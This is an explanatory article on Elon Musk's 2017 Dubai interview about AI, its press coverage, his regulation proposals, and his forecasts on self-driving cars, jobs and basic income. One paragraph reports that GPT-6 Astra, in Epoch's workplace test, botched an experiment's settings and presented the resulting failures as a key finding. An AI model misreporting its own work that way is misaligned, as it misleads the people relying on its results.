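# Mohammad Al Gergawi's 2017 interview with Elon Musk on artificial intelligence

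## The interview, Al Gergawi's questions and the press coverage

On 13 February 2017, Mohammad Al Gergawi, a minister in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) government, interviewed the entrepreneur Elon Musk on stage at the World Government Summit in Dubai. Al Gergawi chairs this annual meeting of governments, now called the World Governments Summit. They talked mainly about artificial intelligence (AI), but also about electric cars, tunnels and Mars. Musk described AI far smarter than people as a danger. He forecast that self-driving cars and robots would cause mass unemployment, thought that a universal basic income would become necessary, and suggested that people might in time merge with machines.

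Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as driving a car. Artificial general intelligence, which Musk also called "deep AI", can do all the intellectual work people do. Musk was thinking of a form much smarter than the smartest human. A universal basic income is a regular payment to every citizen, whether or not they work. A brain-computer interface is a device that passes signals directly between a brain and a computer.

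### The setting

Musk was the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Six months before the interview, Hackett (2016), in *Watch Elon Musk Divulge His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence*, had noted that Musk often voiced his worries about AI and that he backed OpenAI, at the time a non-profit research organisation. Musk also sat on President Donald Trump's panel of economic advisers, and Newsweek reported that he had recently been criticised for staying on it.

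Al Gergawi had been Minister of Cabinet Affairs since 2006. According to his biography on the World Governments Summit website, *His Excellency Mohammad bin Abdullah Al Gergawi*, his portfolio also included "future foresight" from February 2016 to July 2020, with a mandate to write a national strategy for it. His title in 2017 was therefore Minister of Cabinet Affairs and the Future, and asking a guest what life would be like in fifty years fit that role.

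The 2017 summit was the fifth, and ran from 12 to 14 February. Arab News' *World Government Summit 2017 kicks off in Dubai* (2017) put attendance at more than 4,000 people from 139 countries. Al Gergawi spoke of 138 governments in the same article, and the organisers' later account, World Government Summit's *WGS Annual Meeting 2017*, gives "over 150 countries". The programme, World Government Summit's *Agenda 2017* (2017), lists the heads of the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank among the speakers. Several sessions dealt with topics that Musk would also discuss. Mattar Al Tayer, chairman of Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority, spoke on self-driving transport, Travis Kalanick of Uber spoke on urban mobility, and Elizabeth Rhodes, who directed research on basic income at the start-up investor Y Combinator, sat on a panel about the legacy of the 21st century.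 Television journalists, many of them from CNN, moderated much of the main programme, but Al Gergawi, the summit's chairman, moderated "A Conversation with Elon Musk" himself.

Dubai's Crown Prince, Hamdan bin Mohammed, and its Deputy Ruler, Maktoum bin Mohammed, watched the interview, according to Dubai Protocol's *In the presence of Hamdan and Maktoum bin Mohammed, Al Gergawi interviews* (2017). Their father, the ruler of Dubai and prime minister of the UAE, had received Musk that morning at the hotel where the summit was held.

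AFP's *Tesla takes on Gulf gas guzzlers* (2017) reported that Tesla announced its new Gulf headquarters in Dubai on the day of the interview, and that the ruler told local authorities to give the company logistical support. The next day, Al Tayer's transport authority said it had agreed to buy 200 Teslas for the city's taxi fleet, according to a Reuters story that Fortune ran as *Get Ready for Tesla Taxis in Dubai* (2017). So Musk was talking to prospective customers when he advised governments to think about electric vehicles, and his forecasts about self-driving cars concerned a product he sold. His warnings about superhuman AI had no obvious link to the launch.

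### What Al Gergawi asked

Reporters quoted Musk at length but mostly paraphrased Al Gergawi's questions. The order of the questions is only partly clear. Musk comes on stage at about 27:30 in the video of the session, and Electrek's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk says ‘almost all new cars will be self-driving’* says the conversation lasted roughly thirty minutes. Patel's *Elon Musk Wonders If Maybe Aliens Already Live Among Us* places the central question about AI near 38:30, some eleven minutes in. The order of the other questions has to come from the written summaries, and Diplomatic Courier, which covered the widest range of subjects, arranged its summary by theme.

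Al Gergawi asked what life would look like in twenty years and in fifty. Musk answered that any fifty-year prediction made today would be wrong, and pointed out that people reached the moon 66 years after the Wright brothers first flew in 1903. He was more willing to make predictions about the nearer future, mainly about cars. Al Gergawi also asked which challenges civilisation would soon face. According to Newsweek, Musk brought up AI in reply as "one of the most troubling questions".

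In the exchange that Patel timed, Al Gergawi then described one view, that AI "will end humanity", and "another school of thought", that AI will benefit it, and asked, "Which one is it?" Musk replied that it was both. He compared the arrival of digital superintelligence, his other name for AI smarter than any human, to a visit from super-intelligent aliens.

Al Gergawi followed up on the aliens by asking whether Musk believed they would visit within twenty years. According to the World Government Summit's own later article, *Elon Musk* (2018), Musk first steered the answer back to AI ("digital super-intelligence will be like an alien") and then, when Al Gergawi pressed him, said that life elsewhere seemed probable. Al Gergawi also asked what advice he had for the 139 governments present, and Musk's first piece of advice was to pay close attention to the development of AI. Another question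 was about a remark others had attributed to Musk, that he wanted to die on Mars. Musk corrected it, saying he had no wish to die there, but since everyone dies somewhere, Mars might be an exciting place for it.

Al Gergawi asked Musk to choose between two outcomes for AI, ruin and benefit. This framing gave the view that AI might end humanity equal standing with the hopeful view before an audience of officials, and it left out the possibility that AI might matter less than either side supposed. It also treated AI as one thing. Musk rejected the choice, and elsewhere in the interview he distinguished between kinds of AI, exempting narrow AI such as vehicle autonomy from his warning. Al Gergawi's request for advice moved Musk from predicting what would happen to saying what governments should do, and it presupposed that there was something for them to do.

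Al Gergawi described two schools of thought without siding with either, as interviewers commonly do, so none of this reveals his own view. At the summit's opening he had said "the tools to build the future" were within reach, but he was talking about cooperation between governments and did not mention AI.

The conversation also covered topics other than AI. Musk predicted that video games would become indistinguishable from reality and praised physics as a way of thinking about counterintuitive things. He said he asks applicants to his companies to tell him the story of their lives and explain exactly how they solved their hardest problems.

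### What the press made of it

The press drew several different stories from the half-hour interview. CNBC, the American business broadcaster, led with the merging of people and machines. Other outlets reprinted its quotations, including Fortune, ITPro in *Elon Musk*, and Deamer (2017) in *Cyborg Future?*, written for the science site Live Science. Another group of outlets stressed basic income. The magazine Fast Company published a long version of Musk's answer on that subject. Business Insider's *Elon Musk doubles down on universal basic income* took its quotations from that version, as did the Basic Income Earth Network (2017), an organisation that follows the debate on such payments. Newsweek had its own quotations and covered nearly everything in the interview, but its headline also stressed basic income. That headline reappears with the original date in Bort (2017), in *Elon Musk says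 governments will have to introduce ‘universal basic income’*.

AFP wrote about the Tesla launch and took a quotation on self-driving cars from the interview. Electrek, which covers electric vehicles, also led with the cars, while Patel led with extraterrestrials.

The World Government Summit, which organised the event, published its own account, *Elon Musk warns global governments about the future*, on 14 February 2017. It opens with Musk's reply to Al Gergawi's request for advice, in which he called for governments to watch AI closely. It then covers electric transport and unemployment, gives two sentences to humans merging with machines, and ends with the new Tesla models. The release presented Musk as briefing governments on regulation, whereas the outlets that relied on CNBC presented him as wanting everybody to become a cyborg.

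### From "probably" to "must"

Press reports that humans must become cyborgs were based on a sentence that Musk hedged twice. In CNBC's wording, which Fortune and others reprinted, he said that over time "I think we will probably see a closer merger" of biological and digital intelligence. ITPro ran that quotation under the headline "Humans must merge with AI to survive". The British edition of the International Business Times chose *Elon Musk says humans need to merge with machines*, and added "or risk becoming irrelevant". The Next Web published *Elon Musk is convinced we need to become machines* (2017), and the design magazine Dezeen wrote that humans "will need to digitally enhance their brains". The technology site eTeknix made the boldest change in *Elon Musk*, whose headline put "Humans Must Merge with Machines or Become Irrelevant" in quotation marks as if Musk had said it, although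 the article quoted him saying "probably".

Replacing "We will probably see" with "must" changes the meaning as well as the tone. "We will probably see" is a forecast, which events can confirm or refute. "Must" is either a recommendation or a claim that people have no other way to survive, which would need an argument that every alternative fails. The quotations contain no such argument. Musk did give a reason why a fast brain-computer interface might be worth having, but he hedged again, saying it "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". The control problem is how to keep an AI smarter than people under human control, and the usefulness problem is Musk's phrase for the worry that people will have nothing to contribute once machines do everything better. ITPro wrote "to survive", but nothing in the remarks it quoted mentions survival.

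The headlines had some basis, though. If machines outdo people at everything, and merging with machines is the remedy, then a person who wants to stay useful has a reason to merge. Fortune paraphrased this fairly when it presented merging as Musk's suggestion "for humans who want to stay relevant". Without that condition, the suggestion would read as an order to everyone.

Other accounts of the session support the weaker reading. Newsweek, which did not credit CNBC, quoted Musk as saying that "there is a path to having some sort of merger", and the summit's release called merging "one potential path forward". Musk did, by contrast, describe basic income as a necessity. Newsweek and the summit's release both quoted him as saying "I don't think we're going to have a choice", so Newsweek's headline that governments "will have to" introduce the payment was accurate. In Fast Company's version,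 he insisted that he did not hope for mass unemployment but thought it would probably happen.

### How far the record can be trusted

The coverage contains several errors, most of them small. Newsweek said the interview took place on a Wednesday. It took place on a Monday, the date in the Associated Press caption that Diplomatic Courier printed, and Newsweek's own article is dated that Monday. Newsweek also described universal basic income as "an income for the unemployed", although a universal income would also go to people with jobs. Lovin Dubai's *6 Things That Elon Musk Said In Dubai Last Week* says Musk spoke for 45 minutes, while Electrek gives 30.

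Two outlets misreported what Musk said. According to Deamer, Musk said that a computer can send out a trillion bits per second, while a person is limited by the speed of typing. ITPro turned this into a comparison of how fast computers and people process data, and blamed our "slow uptake of information", although the quotation it had just printed ended with the words "particularly output". Patel reported Musk's rough estimate that a civilisation able to travel at a tenth of the speed of light could populate the galaxy in about ten million years. The Indian edition of the International Business Times turned this into an assumption that aliens are bound to take over the galaxy within the next 10 to 20 million years.

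Even careful reports quote Musk differently. On brains and computers, CNBC quotes him as saying "digital version of yourself", while the summit's release has "digital extension of yourself". His question about work is "how are people going to have meaning?" in Fast Company, "How will people then have meaning?" in Newsweek, and "how do people then have 'meaning'" in the summit's version. The meaning is the same, so the differences look like the result of transcribing speech quickly and tidying it. The differences affect the meaning more in his comparison with aliens. In Newsweek's text, Musk asks listeners to imagine being "very confident" that super-intelligent aliens will arrive in ten years, or twenty at most. The summit's 2018 article omits the words about confidence. Patel's quotation joins two fragments with an ellipsis and has people "living with aliens on Earth in ten years", which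 sounds much more like a dated prediction.

The Basic Income Earth Network introduced Fast Company's passage as Musk's words "in full", but the passage is probably incomplete. It lacks a sentence, quoted by both Newsweek and the summit, in which he says on the same subject that there would be no choice. In the summit's version, Musk endorses basic income and then mentions needing to think about what to do. Fast Company has these remarks in the opposite order, so at least one of the two rearranged or cut what he said.

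The number of articles that carry a quotation is a poor guide to its accuracy. The merger sentence appears in at least half a dozen outlets, but those that name a source all name CNBC, so they count as one source. Newsweek and the summit provide better support because their different wording suggests that they transcribed the interview separately. The substance of Musk's main answers on AI, jobs, basic income and merging is well supported, but their exact wording is often uncertain. Readers can check it against the video, which Electrek, Teslarati's *“A Conversation with Elon Musk” at the World Government Summit 2017* and SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk worries about a future of dangerous robots and unemployable humans* (2017) all embedded.

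Readers looking for a transcript can easily pick up the wrong one. The Singju Post's "Elon Musk's Interview 2017" is from a July 2017 meeting of American state governors, where Musk called AI the "greatest risk we face as a civilization" (Morris, 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*). Al Gergawi and Musk also spoke again at the summit on 15 February 2023, in a session whose title, *A Conversation with Elon Musk 2.0* (2023), only adds "2.0" to that of the first.

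## What Musk meant by "deep AI" and what he asked of governments

Musk's warning in Dubai did not cover narrow AI such as self-driving software, because it is "narrowly trying to achieve a certain function", as the World Government Summit quoted him. The "dangerous situation" he warned of was deep AI, meaning AI "much smarter than the smartest human on Earth".

### Narrow AI and deep AI

"Narrow" describes how many different tasks a system can do, while "much smarter than the smartest human" describes how well it does them. A system could do an enormous range of tasks and still do some of them worse than a competent person, and Musk had no name for such a system.

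Today's leading models are like that. OpenAI's 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model of that name scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics. OpenAI also lists filling in online forms, updating customer records, analysing scientific data and testing software among the model's abilities. These abilities are broad but uneven, as Lee showed in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind the 167 of Claude Fable 5.1, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

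People who follow the field disagree about what to call such models. According to the AI newsletter Latent Space, Greg Brockman of OpenAI said at GPT-6 Astra's launch that artificial general intelligence had arrived. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, preferred "almost" or "jagged" for Anthropic's next model. Even if Brockman is right, Musk's definition also requires a mind well above the best human one, and no released model is that capable in every area.

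Musk's reason for exempting cars is also weaker than it looks. In July 2017 he gave American state governors an example of dangerous AI, according to The Singju Post's transcript. Someone tells an AI to maximise the value of a share portfolio. It buys defence stocks, bets against consumer stocks, and then starts a war by hacking an airline's routing system and sending an airliner over a conflict zone. The AI's goal is as narrow as a car's, but the AI is dangerous because of the range of things it can do to reach that goal. Car software can only drive, which makes it safer in this respect than a general-purpose model that can browse, write code and send messages.

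### The alien comparison as an argument

Musk's comparison with aliens contains an argument for acting early. If people knew that beings far more intelligent than themselves would land within ten years, or "20 years at the most", they would surely start preparing before the landing. They could not predict what the visitors would do, because it is hard to predict a mind much cleverer than one's own. Digital superintelligence would be a similar arrival, so people should start preparing for it now. Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek had already made much the same comparison in a newspaper article in 2014.

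The argument holds even if listeners are not "very confident", in Newsweek's wording, that the landing will happen. People insure their houses against fires they do not expect, and a one-in-ten chance of such a visit would justify some preparation. How much depends on the odds and the cost of preparing, and most of the disagreement with Musk has been about those.

The alien comparison also helps to explain why Musk answered "both" when Al Gergawi asked whether AI would end humanity or benefit it. Humanity could not benefit from AI if AI ended it, so Musk could have meant that AI will do much good and much harm, or that it might turn out very well or very badly and nobody yet knows which. The comparison fits the second meaning better, because such aliens might bring cures or might conquer humanity. His later statements also fit it better. *Elon Musk on AI* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a forum post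 summarising a July 2026 interview with The Economist, reports that Musk predicted an "age of amazing abundance" while accepting some risk of catastrophe, which he had earlier put at 10 to 20 per cent.

An open letter that Musk signed in 2015 expressed a similar view in milder language. The World Government Summit described the letter as a warning that carelessness could end humanity, but the passage it printed mentions only "potential pitfalls" and says more about the hope of ending disease and poverty.

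The comparison with aliens is flawed because people build AI, choose what to train it on, and can test each version before releasing it, whereas they would have had no part in forming an alien's aims. OpenAI, for example, describes GPT-6 Astra as its best-aligned model, meaning the one that best follows human intentions, and says it designed a new test of whether the model restrains its own behaviour. Engineers can also study a weaker model before they make a stronger one, while aliens would arrive fully developed.

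This difference undermines Musk's premise that people cannot know what is coming, but it supports his conclusion. An early start is more useful with AI than it would be with aliens, because people can change the AI that arrives as well as prepare for it.

Musk could reply that building something does not guarantee understanding or controlling it. Developers train a large model by adjusting billions of numbers until its output improves, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they can test it only in the situations they think of. Even measuring AI's effect on their own work has proved difficult. METR, an evaluation organisation, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were both significantly uncertain about how to interpret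 much of the evidence. That uncertainty concerns the pace of research, not what goes on inside a model, but these are the people best placed to know. Outsiders know less, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

AI is also doing part of the work of building AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised METR's central estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to this summary, AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. The fact that people build AI becomes less reassuring as AI does more of the work.

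### The objections of 2017

Three well-known critics disputed different parts of the argument. Andrew Ng, who led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu until March 2017, disputed the timing. He had said in 2015 that he did not worry about AI turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars, and people still often used the comparison two years later. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told TechCrunch in July 2017 that people who warned of catastrophe generally did not work in AI and did not know how hard it was to make anything work. He also asked what behaviour Musk's proposed regulation was meant to change. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said in a broadcast that month that doomsday talk was "pretty irresponsible" because slowing AI down would delay safer cars and better medical diagnosis. Musk answered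 that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

Zuckerberg's view has changed the most since then. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence was in sight, that his company meant to build it, and that it would raise new safety concerns. He is now close to Musk on timing, though he remains more hopeful. Ng still holds the same conclusion, but his main reason for it has changed. In 2023 he told the Australian Financial Review that large technology companies were encouraging fears of extinction to obtain rules that would hurt open-source competitors. Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has publicly graded them every year since. He predicted, for example, that no robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would appear before 2048.

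Ng's comparison with Mars is less convincing now that several companies openly say they are trying to build superintelligence. His later argument does not depend on how capable AI is, and it fits Musk better than it would have in 2017, because Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. Brooks's point about the difficulty of making things work has held up better, and tests of AI on ordinary jobs support it.

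### The forecast after almost ten years

Ten years from the interview is 13 February 2027, and twenty years is 2037. Musk offered the dates as part of a thought experiment, so calling them a forecast is a little unfair. However, Patel took them as Musk's real expectation, and Musk's later remarks are consistent with that.

The most watched measure of progress is METR's "time horizon". METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that an AI model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models were improving quickly at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure. METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months. The 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities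 were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant, but a consistent error in the human timings could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. METR may also have used more capable people for the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time, and the reanalysis did not test for this.

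A long time horizon does not mean that a model can replace an employee. Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, and companies can train models heavily on such work. Models did worse on work that needed judgement. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

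*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths that OpenAI and Google recorded in their own work with lengths that forecasters estimated by combining METR's trend with general test scores. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. This is evidence against using the trend to predict what AI can do in an office, but it does not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

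Epoch AI tested models on its staff's real work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded them as it would grade an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. It counts that as a failure, because somebody would still have to find and fix every mistake. One serious mistake came from GPT-6 Astra, which ran a pilot experiment on other models, set their allowance of text so low that 22 per cent of runs could return no answer, and then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. But Claude Fable 5.1 usually got basic charts right first time, so Epoch dropped them from the test and now partly automates that job.

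In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that six newer models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index, also fell short of Epoch's standard for employees. Leading such an index therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can do an office job properly.

So deep AI in Musk's sense has not arrived, and it would have to come within about two months to meet the earlier date. The later date looks much more plausible than it did in 2017. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has solved open problems in theoretical physics, which almost no one can do and which people regard as a mark of high intelligence. Musk himself told The Economist that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, or by about 2031, which is much harder than outdoing the smartest individual.

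### From watching AI to regulating it

In Dubai, Musk advised governments to watch AI closely because scientists can get "so engrossed in their work" that they do not see its consequences. His reasoning treats inattention as the danger, so having outsiders keep watch is a sensible remedy.

Five months later, Musk gave the American governors a different reason for governments to act. He said companies have to race to build AI because competitors who build it first "will crush you". A company may see the danger and still be unable to stop, because its shareholders will ask why it is falling behind. Watching AI's development does not relieve this pressure. Somebody must be able to tell every company to pause at once, and Musk wanted regulators to do so until they were satisfied that it was safe to continue.

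Musk also wanted governments to act before AI caused any harm. Regulation usually follows a series of accidents, a public outcry and years of resistance from industry. He accepted that this had worked tolerably for cars, aircraft, food and drugs, whose failures hurt some people without threatening society as a whole. He argued that waiting for harm before regulating AI would be too late.

Governor Doug Ducey of Arizona objected that nobody yet knew what they would be regulating. He said that if he described a colourless, odourless, explosive gas, people would want to ban it, and then they would have no natural gas. He asked what rules Musk wanted beyond "slow down". Musk replied that a new agency should first "gain insight" into what AI companies were doing and write rules afterwards. He did not expect regulation to drive companies abroad, because Boeing had not left the United States to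 escape aviation rules.

This answers the charge of regulating blindly, but it leaves Ducey's question open, since Musk named no rule that the agency might adopt. The agency would start with the step he had recommended in Dubai. Musk had also given the governors a reason to be careful, since a premature rule for AI could last a long time. He said regulations are "immortal" unless somebody removes them, and he recalled early laws that made a person walk ahead of each car with a lantern.

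### What governments did, and Musk's return to the summit

In October 2017, eight months after the interview, the UAE published a national AI strategy and appointed Omar Al Olama, then 27, as its first minister of state for AI. There is no evidence that Musk's advice led to either. The strategy was mainly a plan to use AI in areas such as transport, health and government services, whereas Musk had asked governments to guard the public against it.

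In 2026 the United States came closer to Musk's July 2017 proposal. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, which resembles the "insight" Musk wanted. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement, but in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

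Musk's position has shifted more than once. He spoke to Al Gergawi at the summit again in February 2023, this time by video link, less than three months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. He said that ChatGPT had shown people how advanced AI already was, and that more powerful versions were coming. According to The National, he called AI a bigger risk than cars, planes or medicine and wanted governments to regulate it as they regulate those. He added that regulation might slow AI down a little, and "that could be a good thing".

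Musk sounded different when Al Olama questioned him on 13 February 2025, eight years to the day after the first interview. He was now promoting his own company's chatbot, xAI's Grok 3, which he called "scary smart", and he hoped that no other company's AI would ever again be better than Grok. He still spoke of "deep intelligence", but now said it would direct humanoid robots and make goods and services almost unlimited. *Elon Musk asks US to 'delete all agencies, mind its own business'* (Saseendran, 2025) reported no call for AI regulation. Less than eight years earlier Musk had asked for a new agency to oversee AI, but he was now working for President Trump on cutting the federal government and wanted to "delete entire agencies".

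In the Economist interview of July 2026, Musk doubted that people would still be in control in ten years, and compared the coming gap in intelligence to the one between humans and chimpanzees. He had wanted regulators in 2017 because competition made companies hurry, but he no longer put regulators first and was counting on competition to make companies check each other's work. According to SmokingJoe's summary of the proposal, rival laboratories would spend a week or two examining each other's models before release, and their findings would show when a government needed to step in.

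## Self-driving cars, lost jobs and universal basic income

Musk exempted self-driving cars from his warning about dangerous AI, but he expected them to put a great many people out of work. He told Al Gergawi that within about ten years it would be "very unusual" to build a car that was not fully autonomous (able to drive itself with no human ready to take over). Driving might be the largest source of jobs, he said, so about 12 to 15 per cent of the workforce could lose their jobs over 20 years. He expected robots to do more and more other jobs better than people. Goods and services would become plentiful and cheap, but people without jobs would still need an income, so he thought a universal basic income would be "necessary".

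Only the first half of Musk's argument depends on self-driving cars. If robots come to do nearly every job better than people, it hardly matters whether drivers or accountants lose their jobs first. A mistake about cars would therefore weaken the case for his timetable more than the case for his conclusion.

Musk was predicting all this rather than hoping for it. In the passage that the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN) reprinted, he called finding meaning without work a "much harder challenge" than paying people.

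### Why the fleet changes slowly

Musk expected a delay between the first self-driving cars and any large effect on jobs, because cars last a long time. He said there were about 2 billion cars in the world and capacity to build about 100 million a year, according to Electrek. At that rate, replacing them all would take 20 years, even if every new car were self-driving from the start.

In practice, new cars would change over gradually. Suppose the self-driving share of new cars rises steadily from zero in 2017 to 100 per cent in 2027, and new cars replace 5 per cent of the fleet each year. The share averages one half over those ten years, so by 2027 self-driving cars make up 10 × 5 × ½ = 25 per cent of all cars. After that they gain five points a year, reaching 75 per cent in 2037 and 100 per cent in 2042.

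Musk overestimated the number of cars in the world. The International Organization of Motor Vehicle Manufacturers counted about 1.28 billion vehicles in use in 2015, including lorries and buses, which would cut the replacement time to about 13 years. American figures support his estimate of the replacement time better. In July 2017 he told the state governors that the country replaced only about 5 per cent of its vehicles each year, according to GeekWire. S&P Global Mobility counted about 289 million cars and light trucks on American roads in 2025, and Americans buy about 16 million new ones a year, or 5.5 per cent of the total. At that rate, replacing them all would take 18 years.

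However, most cars belong to people who drive themselves, and replacing those cars puts nobody out of work. About 3.8 million Americans drove for a living in 2015, according to the US Department of Commerce's *The Employment Impact of Autonomous Vehicles*, published in August 2017. Replacing one vehicle for each of them would take less than 25% of one year's vehicle sales. Heavy lorries would take longer to replace because manufacturers build far fewer of them, but taxi and van drivers could lose their jobs well before most private cars were replaced. The 20-year delay therefore protects drivers less than Musk suggested.

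### The ten-year forecast

The deadline for Musk's forecast is February 2027, and he will miss it by a very wide margin. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). The Chinese firm Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, by its own count (Pony AI, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, 2026), and its rival WeRide had more than 2,300 a month later (东方财富网, *Robotaxi双子星三季报*, 2026). The three fleets, built over several years, total about 9,000 vehicles, which is fewer than the number of cars the world's factories build in an hour.

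The total leaves out Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) gives no fleet size, but reports that Apollo Go drove about 34 million kilometres autonomously in the third quarter of 2026 and had a presence in 30 cities. Even if Apollo Go and the smaller operators tripled the total, there would still be fewer than one driverless car for every 3,000 cars built in a single year.

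Tesla, whose cars Musk had in mind, is behind these companies. Its driverless taxis had covered a total of nearly 3.2 million kilometres by the end of September 2026, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026). That is less than a tenth of the distance Apollo Go covered in one quarter. Tesla also had 1.74 million subscribers to its "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" software, but those cars are not fully autonomous because a person must watch the road while using it.

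On 3 September Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel. Tesla (2026) reported building 464,391 vehicles in the third quarter, all but 7,004 of them its two best-selling models. If Tesla counts Cybercabs among those 7,004, they were at most 1.5 per cent of its output. Customers may be able to buy a Cybercab by the end of 2026, but Dow (2026) points out in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that they will not be able to use it.

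Musk also said that almost all new cars will be "capable of full autonomy", and that Teslas already had the sensors and "probably enough compute power", according to Smart Cities World Forums' *Tesla launches in UAE as CEO predicts future of mass autonomy* (2017). By that wording, a car might count if it only needed better software, but the forecast would still not hold, because Tesla builds about 2 per cent of the world's cars. The 2017 Teslas were not ready either. Musk admitted on stage that their computers might need an upgrade, and Tesla missed its own target of full self-driving by the end of that year. Nearly nine years later, Tesla was promising unsupervised driving in customers' cars for "next year", according to Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026), and it skipped a question about upgrades for owners of an older Tesla computer.

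It is too early to judge Musk's 20-year forecast to the governors that by 2037 driving a car oneself would be "like having a horse". Waymo wants 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, and growing fivefold in each of the four years after that would take it to 12.5 million. That would be hard for a company that first has to double its fleet by the end of 2026, a target reported in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026).

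Waymo has plenty of customers. Hubbard (2026) reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there. Profit is harder to achieve because its cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. Joshua Hong of Fortune (2026) reported in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division containing Waymo and several other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in one quarter.

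### Who drives for a living

Newsweek quoted Musk as saying that 20 years is a short time "to have something like 12-15 percent of the workforce be unemployed". He did not name a country. The CNBC report that CNBC Africa carried paraphrased this as 12 to 15 per cent of the "global workforce", which would mean more than 400 million people. No published quotation supports that paraphrase.

The Commerce Department's study counted 15.5 million US workers in 2015 whose occupations self-driving vehicles could affect. That is about 11 per cent of workers, close to Musk's range. However, 11.7 million of them drive as part of another job, including builders, repairers, home care aides and police officers. Self-driving vehicles wouldn't do the rest of their work, and the department thought these workers might well gain, because they could use the travelling time for something else.

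The other 3.8 million drove lorries, buses, taxis and delivery vans, and driverless vehicles could replace them. They made up about 2.7 per cent of workers, so Musk's figure is roughly five times too high for the jobs directly at risk. The Center for Global Policy Solutions' *Stick Shift* similarly estimated that a rapid switch to driverless vehicles would eliminate more than four million jobs. It also found that 93.2 per cent of people in driving occupations had no bachelor's degree, which would make moving into office work difficult for many of them.

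The claim that driving might be "the single largest employer" has the same weakness. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 4.6 million retail salespeople in 2015, more than all professional drivers combined. Driving exceeds that number only if it includes everyone who drives at work, but office and administrative support, a similarly broad category, employed nearly 22 million Americans.

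### Whether new work replaces the old

Losing 12 per cent of jobs would not necessarily cause 12 per cent unemployment. Farming's share of American employment fell by about 12 percentage points after the Second World War, from 16 per cent in 1945 to 4 per cent in 1970, according to *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005). There was no mass unemployment, because factories, shops and offices were hiring.

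Economists attribute this partly to new tasks. When machines take over some work, goods become cheaper and people become richer, and they spend the money on things that require new kinds of work. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, found that about six in ten American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940.

Musk could answer that former farm workers moved into jobs that machines could not do. He predicts "fewer and fewer" such jobs, so a robot may take a worker's new job as well as the old one. If he is right, the historical record is little reassurance, because all of it comes from a time when each machine could do only a narrow range of tasks.

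People could keep working even if robots did their jobs better, as long as robots were scarce and could be put to more valuable uses. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary may still keep the secretary, because an hour of surgery is worth more than an hour of typing. But this would not protect wages. If a robot can do a job for two dollars an hour, nobody will pay a person much more than that for the same work, and such a low wage may not be enough to live on. A version of Musk's conclusion could therefore still hold, in which people have jobs but earn too little to manage without help.

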